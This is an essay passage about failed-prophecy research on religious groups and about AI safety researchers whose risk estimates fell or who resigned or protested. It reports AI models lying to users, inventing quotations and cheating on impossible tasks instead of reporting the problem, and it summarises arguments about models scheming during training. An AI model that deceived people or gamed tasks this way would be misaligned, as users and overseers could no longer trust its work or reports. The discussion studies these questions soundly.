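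The researchers also influenced the group they were observing. Martin gave Riecken the title "Brother Henry" and a high spiritual rank, and Riecken wrote that he could have taken over the movement. When the saucers failed to arrive, he pressed members to admit it, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help, and Laughead replied that he had given up too much to doubt. Riecken took this as confirmation of the theory, went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin, who had been in tears, wrote the message about the group's light only after that. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their observers made up a third of the membership, so nobody can say what the group would have done without them.

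The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later taught new students under another name, but she never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her teachings that they compiled. Kelly found that the Laugheads stopped promoting the prophecy, but he found no record that they formally recanted.

Kelly's evidence is strong on recruiting and interference but less complete on belief. Kelly accepts that members kept their faith in the prophecy for at least a few days, and most of the ordinary followers' real names are unknown, so nobody has traced what they believed later. Martin's statement to the magazine is also an odd recantation, since she may have been protecting the rest of her beliefs by saying she never expected a literal rescue. In the same article, Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits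 had been lifted instead.

The group's collapse does not prove that the failed prophecy caused it. Martin fled Chicago because she feared that the authorities would commit her to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. Kelly also cites a historian of UFO belief who found that local saucer clubs often lasted only a few months. Still, very little now supports the book's claim that the leaders' faith came through "firm, unshaken and lasting".

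### How much of the theory is left

Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO belief whom The Debrief interviewed, thinks Kelly focuses too much on recruiting. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general after 1954, which Gulyas sees as support for the theory. Kelly answers that the prediction that failed was the flood, so only continued belief in that prediction, or in the message that explained it away, should count. Festinger and his co-authors applied the same standard to the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in 1844. They didn't argue that the failed prediction should have ended belief in Christianity.

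The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defend the theory on other grounds in QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a reply to a New Yorker article about the controversy. They write that Festinger never predicted that conviction would always grow or that the growth would last, and that thousands of later experiments support dissonance. In one, Christians who believed an article claiming that Jesus was not the son of God afterwards reported stronger belief in his divinity. Experiments of this kind can show that contrary evidence sometimes strengthens belief, but not what happens to a group over the following months, when members can also leave.

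### Shelters and deadlines

The first attempt to repeat the 1956 study came six years later, when Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden studied a Pentecostal group, the Church of the True Word, whose members went into fallout shelters to await a nuclear attack. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When the Bombs Drop*, report that 135 people went in and 103 stayed for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. The members said God had been testing them, and they did not try to win converts despite many opportunities.

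Kelly counts this as a failure of conviction as well as recruiting, but Balch and colleagues report that the members told interviewers their faith was still firm. Balch and colleagues distrust those interviews because they took place after the event, and in their own research members' later memories often didn't match what observers had seen. Selection is also a problem, because almost a quarter of the people who entered the shelters left early. If the interviewers mostly spoke to those who stayed, they would have found firm belief even if nobody's faith had grown.

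The Jehovah's Witnesses, whose leaders had hinted that the world might end in 1975, are a much larger case. Singelenberg (1989), in *It Separated the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that Dutch Witnesses did much more missionary work before 1975 and that their activity fell by a similar amount afterwards. Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 study of the movement's earlier predictions, as Kelly summarises it, also found less recruiting after those predictions failed.

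The organisation nevertheless survived and grew. Christianity Today's *Do Jehovah's Witnesses Still Hold to Their 1984 Doomsday Deadline?* reported that membership rose 6.8% in a single year, the largest increase since 1975, and that many inactive members had become active again. Measuring the movement in 1977 and in 1984 could have led to opposite conclusions about the effects of failed prophecies. The Witnesses may also have had to change their expectations for the movement to last. *When Prophecy Adapts* (Mikkelsen, 2020) starts from the hypothesis that a religion that keeps announcing an imminent end must eventually revise that expectation to survive.

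### Twenty predictions in Montana

The most detailed evidence comes from a small sect in Missoula, Montana, the Baha'is Under the Provisions of the Covenant, which the mainstream Baha'i Faith disavows. Its leader, a chiropractor named Leland Jensen, predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters. Robert Balch and two colleagues began observing the group about a month beforehand, with Jensen's permission, and spent the evening in the shelters with his followers.

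Balch and colleagues judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions, which makes it a fair test of the theory, but its members did the opposite of what the theory predicts. Jensen soon had explanations and new dates, and told his followers to teach as never before. He brought a box of books for them to hand out, but none of them took any. Attendance at the communal meal fell from about 80 on the night before the war was due to 36 at the next one, in mid-May, and to 11 by late September.

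Almost all of the 36 had been among the most active members, which resembles evaporative cooling, but the group became less preoccupied with the prophecy. Nobody at the May meal mentioned the war, although Jensen's third date was only a week away. Over the summer, members talked less about his predictions and more about living by Baha'i principles, and they took apart most of their shelters. They still thought war was inevitable, but their guesses about when ranged from within a year to the end of the century.

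The two effects can work against each other. Suppose the 36 who stayed had been 90% sure of war on the first date and the 44 who left had been 50% sure, for a mean of 68%. When the 44 leave, the mean rises 22 points to 90%. If the remaining 36 then give the next date a 40% chance, the mean falls to 40%, 28 points lower than at the start, even though the less convinced members left. These confidence figures are invented, because Balch and colleagues didn't ask members for any.

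Staying away from meals also didn't mean giving up the faith. After six months, Balch and colleagues could find only four people in Missoula who had stopped believing in Jensen, and three of them had been central figures in the group. Outside Montana, everyone in the Arkansas group left, as did most followers in Colorado and Wyoming, though this rests on eight interviews. Balch and colleagues think isolation and confusion caused much of the loss, since Jensen had no plan for contacting his followers and the followers didn't meet for over two weeks. In Martin's group, too, the believers most likely to stop believing were those who had waited alone. If people leave because they live far from the leader, their departure does little to make the group more extreme.

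Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, went on to make a total of twenty predictions by 1995, including a collision with Halley's comet and the nuclear bombing of New York. Balch and colleagues observed the sect in four separate periods and found that leaders and followers reacted differently. The leaders behaved much as Festinger would have expected. After each failure they sent out more press releases and offered some mixture of seven explanations:

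- the prophecy had come true spiritually;
- some other event had fulfilled it;
- they had miscalculated the date;
- it had been a prediction, which can be wrong, rather than a prophecy from God;
- they had a duty to warn people even if they were unsure;
- God had granted a reprieve;
- God had been testing the members.

After five more failures in less than a year, Chase claimed a 100% record.

Ordinary members lost interest. They made hardly any preparations for the comet due in 1986, and some were already suggesting Jensen might be mistaken or God might be testing them again. The morning after it was due, they went to work as usual. In the 1990s, members who had lived through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take a new date seriously, and one of Jensen's staunchest supporters told potential recruits to ignore Chase's predictions. By 1996 Balch and colleagues could find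 only one member who still placed much emphasis on the predictions. An outsider who read only the sect's press releases would have thought it believed in the dates as strongly as ever.

Many of these members stayed because they still believed in Jensen's mission and had friends and duties in the group. Like Iannaccone's strict churches, the sect kept its committed members, but these weren't the people with the most faith in its forecasts. Members who left rarely blamed the failed dates. They mentioned doctrinal disputes, personal quarrels and, in the 1990s, a new governing council that interfered in their private lives. Disappointment may have made them readier to leave over such things, but the sect itself came out of a schism over who should lead the Baha'is, which shows that such believers could split without a failed prediction.

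### The groups nobody studied

Many scholars of religion have concluded that groups usually survive failed prophecies. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), Kelly argues that this conclusion suffers from survivorship bias, which arises when researchers can only see the cases that lasted. A group that breaks up within a month may leave no members to interview or publications to read.

If scholars are more likely to study groups that survive a failed prophecy, they can conclude that most groups survive when most collapse. Suppose 100 groups make failed predictions, and 70 collapse and 30 survive. If scholars study 60% of the survivors but only 10% of the collapsed groups, their sample will contain 18 survivors and seven collapsed groups. They would report that 72% of groups survive, when the true figure is 30%.

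Kelly also argues that collapse is the most common outcome even among the published cases. Since the bias hides collapses, the true share of groups that collapse is probably higher. An influential 1985 review by J. Gordon Melton named five groups as survivors. Kelly found that two of them had disintegrated immediately and a third had lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. A 1999 review by Lorne Dawson listed a Canadian group as a survivor although Dawson's own source described it as defunct. Both reviews also counted Martin's group as a survivor.

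Small religious groups often fold without any failed prophecy, so a high rate of collapse among groups whose prophecies failed doesn't by itself show that the prophecies were the cause. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare these groups with others of similar age and size that had made no predictions. Kelly finds that groups fare better when they base their predictions on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they rely on a leader's own revelations. The Jehovah's Witnesses fit this pattern. Jensen's sect fits it only partly, because he drew on scripture but also claimed to be a figure from it.

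### What this means for evaporative cooling

Jacobine (2025), who posted Kelly's study on LessWrong, thought it should have implications for Yudkowsky's essay, which uses the 1956 book as a source. The discussion of *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* was mostly about Festinger. One commenter found it ironic that, on Kelly's account, the psychologists had themselves made a bold prediction, seen it fail and campaigned to spread the theory anyway. Another replied that a few researchers knowingly publishing false claims to advance their careers are very different from a group that sincerely keeps believing. The first commenter also doubted, fairly it seems, that Kelly had shown the psychologists knew their main claims were false, rather than only that they had interfered more than they admitted.

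Yudkowsky's essay uses departures to explain why groups become more fanatical after a failed prophecy. If most groups instead shrink, lose interest or fall apart, there is much less to explain. The departures themselves aren't in doubt, since Kelly uses the book's own reports of them as evidence against the book's account. And whatever happened in Martin's group, a group's average conviction rises when its least convinced members leave.

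It is an open question whether the members who stay change their minds, though in Missoula they became less confident in the dates. A proper test of the idea would need each member's level of belief before the event, a record of who left, and the beliefs of those who stayed some months later, and none of these studies has all three.

Estimates of AI risk are also much harder to refute than Jensen's date. A p(doom) is a probability, and it usually has no deadline or one that is decades away. If one researcher gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 50%, they give survival chances of 90% and 50%, so surviving the decade would favour the first estimate by only 1.8 to 1. The second researcher would have reason to reconsider, but the estimate would not be clearly refuted, as Jensen's prediction was on the morning of 30 April 1980, when all his followers knew that he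 had been wrong.

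## People who came to see the risk as lower

A high p(doom) isn't tied to a date that can pass and prove it wrong, so people who lower theirs usually do it gradually, and only some explain why. The clearest figures come from David Dalrymple, who ran a research programme on provably safe AI at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple cut his estimate of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Later that year, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he put his p(doom) below 5%. According to the interview's AI-written introduction, it had been in the seventies in 2022.

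Three others describe a similar change with less precise figures. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit a safety job in December 2025. Alex Turner once spent thousands of hours on proofs that AI systems would tend to seek power. Roger, who wrote *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) and gives only that name, has followed the subject since 2009.

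| Person | Earlier view | Later view | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple | 40–50% | 5–8%, then under 5% | Became an adviser to the ARIA programme and began a new line of alignment work |
| Garriga-Alonso | Worked on alignment, figure unknown | Current methods will probably suffice | Left the job, now mentors research fellows |
| Turner | Accepted arguments he now rejects, figure unknown | "More optimistic" | Works on alignment at Google DeepMind |
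| Roger | At least double the present figure | At most half the earlier figure | Wants the field to grow much faster |

### Language models turned out differently

Much of the older worry was about systems that learn by trial and error, without human examples. Dalrymple dates his concern from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and then beat a version that had studied human games. If a machine could become that good without learning anything from people, it might be extremely capable and share none of their values.

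Language models first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, which Roger argues removes two old problems. Nobody has to turn human values into a formula, because a language model can already answer questions about them. The model is also unlikely to use concepts that people can't follow, because it learned its concepts from human writing. Roger thinks the danger of extinction comes from an AI that understands what people want but doesn't care.

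Dalrymple and Garriga-Alonso think language models can fairly easily be made to care. Dalrymple questioned each new model from GPT-2 onwards and judged none wise until Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 in 2025. He explains the change by citing experiments in which models trained to write insecure code also began praising Hitler. If bad traits occur together like this, good ones may too, so training a model to be honest should make it better in other ways. A model going wrong would also show it openly, as he thinks OpenAI's o3 did by lying so much.

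Garriga-Alonso relies more on predictions that seem to have failed. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), he argues that the classic theory predicted a lot of cheating as companies trained models harder to score well on tasks, and says he has seen much less than he expected. He also cites an experiment in which training against a lie detector cut a model's lies from 25% to 5%.

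Other people see the same models differently. One commenter on Garriga-Alonso's post said that models lied to them every day, and gave an example of ChatGPT inventing quotations from a document. Another noted that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible tasks 35% of the time even when instructed to report the problem instead. Gabriel Alfour, who debated Dalrymple in their *Dialogue* (2026), also reports frequent lies and warns that long conversations with a model change how the person thinks. Dalrymple accepts that models often try to deceive their users. He also says that his evidence for their wisdom is too personal to pass on, so his change of mind gives outsiders little reason to lower their own estimates.

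### An argument that proved too much

Turner became more optimistic after deciding that several standard arguments were wrong. On the website TurnTrout, Turner mainly criticizes the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later, because there are more possible schemers than honest models. On this view, an honest model needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal, because scoring well would help it get the chance to pursue that goal.

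Turner replies that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Training a network on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers leaves out nearly 100 million others. Almost every function that gets the 992 right gets most of the rest wrong, yet real networks learn to add. Counting the possible functions therefore gives little information about which one training will find.

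A reply to the LessWrong version of the essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, objects that Hubinger and others who make counting arguments don't count functions this way. Hubinger says his version counts settings of a network's internal parameters. Turner answers that nobody understands those settings well enough to count them usefully. Turner's argument removes one reason to expect scheming, but it doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. It also leaves out systems that people deliberately train to act on their own, as AI companies now routinely do. Turner still worries about such systems and about misuse by governments.

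Two less detailed accounts also blame faulty arguments. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* is by someone who had lived with alignment researchers and lost faith in a familiar story of doom while reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an influential book on AI risk. *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk* partly blames language, such as calling a car "self-driving" rather than "pre-driven", which makes it sound as if the car has intentions. It is unclear whether either writer ever worked in the field.

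### How far good behaviour should move an estimate

Dalrymple's estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 45% to 6.5% in January, taking the midpoints of his ranges, which divides the odds by about 12. A change that large makes sense if models like today's are about 12 times as likely in a world where AI turns out safe as in one where it ends in catastrophe. Someone who expects AI systems to turn on people only once they are powerful enough to win would expect today's models to behave well in both worlds, and so should hardly change their estimate.

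Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* (2026) expresses a good deal of trust in current models, but mostly because they couldn't seize power if they tried. Garriga-Alonso answers that models often write out their reasoning, aren't yet clever enough to hide their plans there, and have never been seen planning to take over the world. This is a fair reason to lower a risk estimate somewhat, but it is weaker evidence about later systems that could hide their plans, and a factor of 12 seems a large reduction to base on it.

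### Lower risk, or a different idea of doom

A person's p(doom) can also fall because they no longer count some outcomes as doom. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple considers it "one hundred percent inevitable" that biological humans will gradually lose power, and thinks this isn't necessarily bad. If doom included any permanent loss of human control, his estimate could be far above 5%.

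The same problem affects the best-known apparent defectors. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. In 2023 Barnett had described a scenario in which people hand increasing power to AI systems that eventually stop obeying them. Barnett called this very bad and somewhat likely, but put its probability below 50%. Barnett now says that a peaceful and lawful transfer of power to AIs would probably be good or at least neutral. Barnett also says that the main objection was always to violent takeovers and that critics exaggerate the change.

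In a later comment, Barnett calls the extinction of all intelligent life from Earth extremely unlikely over the next several decades. But "intelligent life" here includes AIs, so his claim would still be true if AIs survived and humans didn't. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi says the founders started the company because they believed human-level AI was fairly far off and its problems were easy to solve, and because they didn't mind outcomes that he minds very much. It isn't clear that Besiroglu or Erdil ever had a high p(doom).

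Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are also doubtful cases. Their essay "AI is easy to control" put the risk of extinction from AI at 1%, according to a more pessimistic reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. This shows they were optimists by the end of 2023, but not that they had once been pessimists.

### Why a lower estimate may not lead to leaving

Someone whose p(doom) falls from 30% to 5% can still think AI safety is the best use of their time. Suppose a researcher expects a career in the field to remove one millionth of whatever risk exists. With eight billion people alive, the career saves an expected 8,000 lives multiplied by p(doom), which is 2,400 lives at 30% and 400 at 5%. If they could instead save 100 lives by earning money and giving it away, AI safety still looks four times as good at 5%. Donating would look better only if their p(doom) fell below 1.25%.

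The one-millionth figure is invented, and the true value may shrink along with the risk. If alignment is turning out to be easy, the people already working on it may solve it without more help. If the researcher's contribution were a fifth as large, the 400 lives would become 80, fewer than the alternative would save. Garriga-Alonso seems to have reasoned this way. He argued that Anthropic's researchers should continue because they were doing well, but that most other people should work on something else. His list of better problems included factory farming and the welfare of digital minds.

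Garriga-Alonso stayed close to the field, however, and now supervises fellows at MATS. He is interested in technology that helps people and AI systems cooperate, and in models that stay good as they teach themselves. He considers alignment basically solved for current models but not for future ones. Roger became more optimistic and wants more people in the field. He guesses that 10–20% of the work is done and that there may be only five to 20 years left, so he proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate. A lower estimate of the risk can even make the work more attractive to someone who had thought nothing could help.

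Estimates can also rise again. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026) is by someone who grew less impressed by the case for doom while working for an AI safety organisation, with a p(doom) of 5–15%, but stayed and later became much more worried. A survey taken at the low point would have counted this person as a sceptic within the field.

None of the four people in the table has clearly left AI safety. But people who leave the field altogether are less likely to write essays for it, so these four cases can't show that leaving is rare.

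### What leavers say, and what they leave out

A researcher who stops worrying about AI risk and takes a job at a bank has little reason to publish an explanation, since writing one takes time and may annoy former colleagues. Those who do write are likely to be people who already enjoyed arguing in public or who need to defend their choice of next job.

People also leave for several reasons at once. Dalrymple moved from director to adviser after changing his mind, but this was one of several possible reasons, any of which could have been enough. ARIA limits how long its programme directors serve. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that he decided to move after launching the programme and laying its technical foundations, and that the programme has shifted its focus towards mathematical tools and cybersecurity. He had also given up on the international slowdown that his original plan assumed.

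Research on former members of religious groups shows that their accounts of the group depend on how they left. Those who had been deprogrammed were more likely than those who left on their own to say that the group had brainwashed them. In deprogramming, relatives typically hired someone to break a convert's faith. Deprogrammers may have taught former members to see it that way, though families may also have been more likely to intervene in the worst cases.

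People who leave AI safety face different audiences. Garriga-Alonso was writing for people he would go on working with, and he invited them to attack the weak points in his argument. Fortune reported that when Besiroglu announced the move to Mechanize, the head of the campaign group PauseAI US replied, "You are a traitor". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu begin *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) with critics who say that their work will destroy the world. People replying to such accusations will probably write more about the field's bad arguments than about any doubts or financial motives of their own.

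Memories can also be unreliable, as they were in the Montana sect. Dalrymple divides his beliefs into three periods (1999–2012, 2016–2023 and 2025–2026), but he wrote this history after his latest change of mind, and it may make the changes look neater than they were.

### Records that would give a rate

To measure how often a lower risk estimate leads people to leave the field, researchers would need to collect dated estimates from people still in it, ask them again later, and record where everyone went, including those who lost touch with former colleagues. MATS already surveys its alumni about their jobs. It could also ask participants for their p(doom) at admission and every year afterwards, and look up the jobs of those who stop replying.

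Suppose that 40 of 200 fellows had at least halved their estimates of the risk after a year. If eight of those 40 left the field over the next two years, along with 16 of the other 160, the exit rates would be 20% and 10%. The ten-point difference matters more than the 20% rate, because some people would have left anyway. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance, so MATS would need to follow several cohorts. Exit interviews would be easier to arrange but less reliable, because someone who wants a good reference may mention the salary rather than tell their employer that its main worry is exaggerated.

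## Worried researchers who leave or protest

Worried people leave too, which lowers the average level of concern about AI risk among those who remain. People who leave out of alarm are more likely to explain why in public than people who leave because they have lost interest in AI risk. But others who are just as alarmed stay and argue for change, so counting resignations would miss them.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

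Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or try to improve it by complaining (voice). Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organisation, delays exit and so gives voice more time to work. Hirschman added in a later encyclopedia entry, *Exit and voice* (2008), that the two responses are not mutually exclusive, since someone can complain before resigning or while doing so.

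Hirschman had wondered why Nigeria's railways performed so badly even though they had to compete with trucks. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* explains that the businesses with cargo to ship would have complained loudest, but they had quickly switched to trucks. The government subsidised the railways, so managers didn't much mind the lost revenue and no longer had to listen to the complaints. State schools can suffer in the same way when the parents who care most about education move their children to private ones. Hirschman wrote that in such cases exit "fatally weakened" voice.

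An AI company with a long queue of applicants is in a similar position to the railways. If the researchers who care most about safety resign, the company loses the people most likely to object to a hasty release, and it may replace them before their absence harms the business. Anthropic began with an exit of this kind, when its founders quit OpenAI and started the company in 2021 (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). OpenAI lost people who might have argued for caution from senior positions, though nobody can know whether they would have won those arguments.

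The threat of exit can also strengthen voice. Cato Unbound quotes Hirschman's view that complaints work better when everyone understands that the person complaining might leave. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit and voice as part of a bargain between members and leaders. Leaving hurts members, and leaders can prevent it by choosing a policy that members like better. Using voice also burdens members, but it gets them a share of what both sides gain when nobody leaves.

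Suppose a researcher wants six months of safety tests before each release, and each missing month bothers them as much as losing $100,000. If leaving would cost them $200,000, they will stay as long as the company tests for at least four months. A company that doesn't have to consult them will therefore test for four. If it would accept up to five months rather than lose them, and the two sides split the difference, it will test for four and a half. If leaving would cost $500,000 instead, one month of tests is enough to keep the researcher, and splitting the difference gives three months. A higher cost of leaving keeps worried people in the company but gives its leaders less reason to listen to them.

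### Sceptics inside safety organisations

The theory applies to disagreement in either direction, because members judge for themselves whether their organisation is getting worse. A safety researcher at an AI company who puts the risk at 50% may think the company is moving too fast, while a researcher at a safety charity who puts it at 2% may think the charity is frightening people needlessly. If both resign, the average risk estimate falls at the company and rises at the charity, and each organisation loses someone who might have corrected its mistakes.

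However, leaving probably costs worried researchers more than sceptics. Sceptics can take ordinary machine-learning jobs and will often earn more, while worried researchers may have to give up shares worth more than several years' salary. If so, sceptics have less financial reason to stay, which would raise the field's average risk estimate over time. This is a guess based on incentives, since nobody has published exit rates for either group.

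Some sceptics stay, like the safety-organisation employee whose p(doom) was 5–15%. Hirschman's theory suggests they may stay because they are attached to their colleagues, but they may also stay for the salary or because they think even a 5% risk is far too high.

### MIRI gives up on solving the problem in time

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave up technical research, or at least made it a lower priority. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 MIRI had turned to alignment. In December 2020 Soares wrote that its latest research programme had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue.

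A year later Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone" and could only prepare for some unknown miracle. On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing a strategy of "Death with Dignity". It appeared on April Fools' Day, but the despair was real. He argued that humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment and that people should try to make the failure more dignified, which he measured by the log-odds of survival. By that measure, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is worth about as much as raising it from 33% to 50%, because each roughly doubles the odds. This gives someone without hope a reason to keep working. Measured in expected lives, though, going from 33% to 50% is worth about 17 times as much as going from 1% to 2%.

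In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its main work. Its strategy update, MIRI (2024), explains that its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would find a technical solution in time, but had also been surprised by how seriously the public and politicians took the danger after ChatGPT's release. At a forum in the US Senate, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI or, failing that, the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

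When MIRI abandoned research, its update described the situation as "a little less bleak" than it had seemed a year earlier, so the move was not a sign that its risk estimates had risen again. People choose between research and campaigning based on which they expect to help more, and that can change while their p(doom) stays the same or even falls.

Not all staff agreed with the decision. In a footnote to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that MIRI had a greater advantage in research, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. MIRI published the objection alongside the announcement, which is an unusually open form of voice. Its researchers also disagreed about how soon AGI would arrive. In an autumn 2023 poll, most of them expected it within ten years, but one expected it to take 52 years.

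A new strategy also changes which people suit an organization. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where Malo (2024) posted the same update, a commenter asked whether staff whom MIRI may have hired partly for their optimism about solving alignment could switch to policy and outreach. Those who still thought the problem was solvable had the most reason to leave, while new recruits would probably share the view that governments had to intervene. MIRI was hiring at the time, and in a progress report that December, MIRI (2024) projected that its spending would rise from $5.6 million in 2024 to between $6.5 million and $7 million in 2025, depending mostly on how many people it hired. Neither document compares the risk estimates of people who joined with those of people who left.

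Moving into advocacy was risky for MIRI. It didn't know how many of the donors who had paid for alignment research would also fund campaigning, and its $16 million of reserves would last just over two years. One commenter on the update worried that if alignment seemed to go well over the next few years, MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings, even if the progress was an illusion. An organisation that has told the public that alignment research will fail may also find it harder to listen to employees who begin to doubt this.

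### Three resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. That June he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. He stayed in the field, publishing forecasts of how AI might develop, including the scenario *AI 2027*, and campaigning for more openness from AI companies.

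Mrinank Sharma seems to have left both Anthropic and the AI safety field. He led research on safeguards at Anthropic until February 2026, when he posted a resignation letter that Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026) calls cryptic. In it, he drew on the poets Rainer Maria Rilke and William Stafford and warned that humanity's wisdom would have to grow along with its power. According to The Independent's *AI safety expert quits Anthropic and says the ‘world is in peril’*, he planned to move back to the UK, write poetry and "become invisible". He was worried about a series of connected crises, so it is hard to infer his p(doom) from the letter.

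Hirschman noticed that some exits are almost a form of voice. He thought that hippies, by withdrawing from society so spectacularly, were trying to influence the people they had rejected. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 was an exit of this kind. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that Coxon called on other staff to rethink their work. The resignation reached more than 100 million people, whereas raising the same concerns in a staff meeting would have reached a few dozen.

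In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but expected the pressure to race to make it cut corners. eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* describes this fear as structural, because the pressure comes from other companies and from competition between the United States and China. This limits what complaining inside the company can achieve, because Anthropic's managers could agree with a complaint entirely and still believe that slowing down alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor.

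### Staying, and coming back

Evan Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but kept his job. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes his estimate of more than 10% and his statement that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents the two men as accepting the same reasoning about competition but disagreeing about whether it justified staying.

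The two responses helped each other. Coxon's exit drew the attention, but a company can dismiss a former employee of four months, as someone who barely knew the place, much more easily than the head of its own alignment research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that such resignations had become fairly common, but the public support from current staff was new.

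Another of those supporters was Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems. He wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, though this was his impression rather than a survey result. If this is true, the most worried people are not leaving Anthropic so fast that few remain in senior roles. One possible reason, based on Hirschman's theory, is that senior staff have more influence and so more to lose by leaving. But the company may also have hired more worried people in its early years, or senior staff may see more alarming evidence.

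By contrast, Paul Christiano, who had left OpenAI in 2021, announced on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, that he was joining the board of the OpenAI nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, which gives its members far more power than an employee who complains.

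Christiano joined the OpenAI board even though he thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, if the world gets through the first. They are not comparable with his 2023 estimates, which had no fixed calendar deadline. His decision shows that a worried person can see high risk as a reason to join a company as well as a reason to leave.

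### Complaining together

Employees can also complain as a group, which makes it harder for an employer to single anyone out. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report for the US government that found serious concern among staff at leading AI companies. In June, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to set up anonymous channels for concerns about risk, and not to punish staff who go public when those channels fail. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there signed anonymously.

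Two years later, signing had become much easier. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by 2 August. Most signers gave their names. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so Anthropic employees who signed were hardly defying management.

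A count quoted in Zvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compares the signatures with the number of people who list each company on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures, 28 July 2026 | People on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares depend heavily on the LinkedIn figures. If Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees, as Fore reported, its share could be as high as 22%. The organisers also seem to have concentrated on senior people, and these figures don't distinguish people who refused to sign from those who were never asked.

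A signature is also weak evidence of a person's p(doom). The letter mentions a "real risk" of losing control but gives no probability, and it doesn't call for a slowdown now. Leo Gao of OpenAI signed because he saw a deadly race that companies could survive only by coordinating. Another OpenAI employee also signed, but opposed a halt and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" with superintelligent machines. Zvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because a more explicit letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

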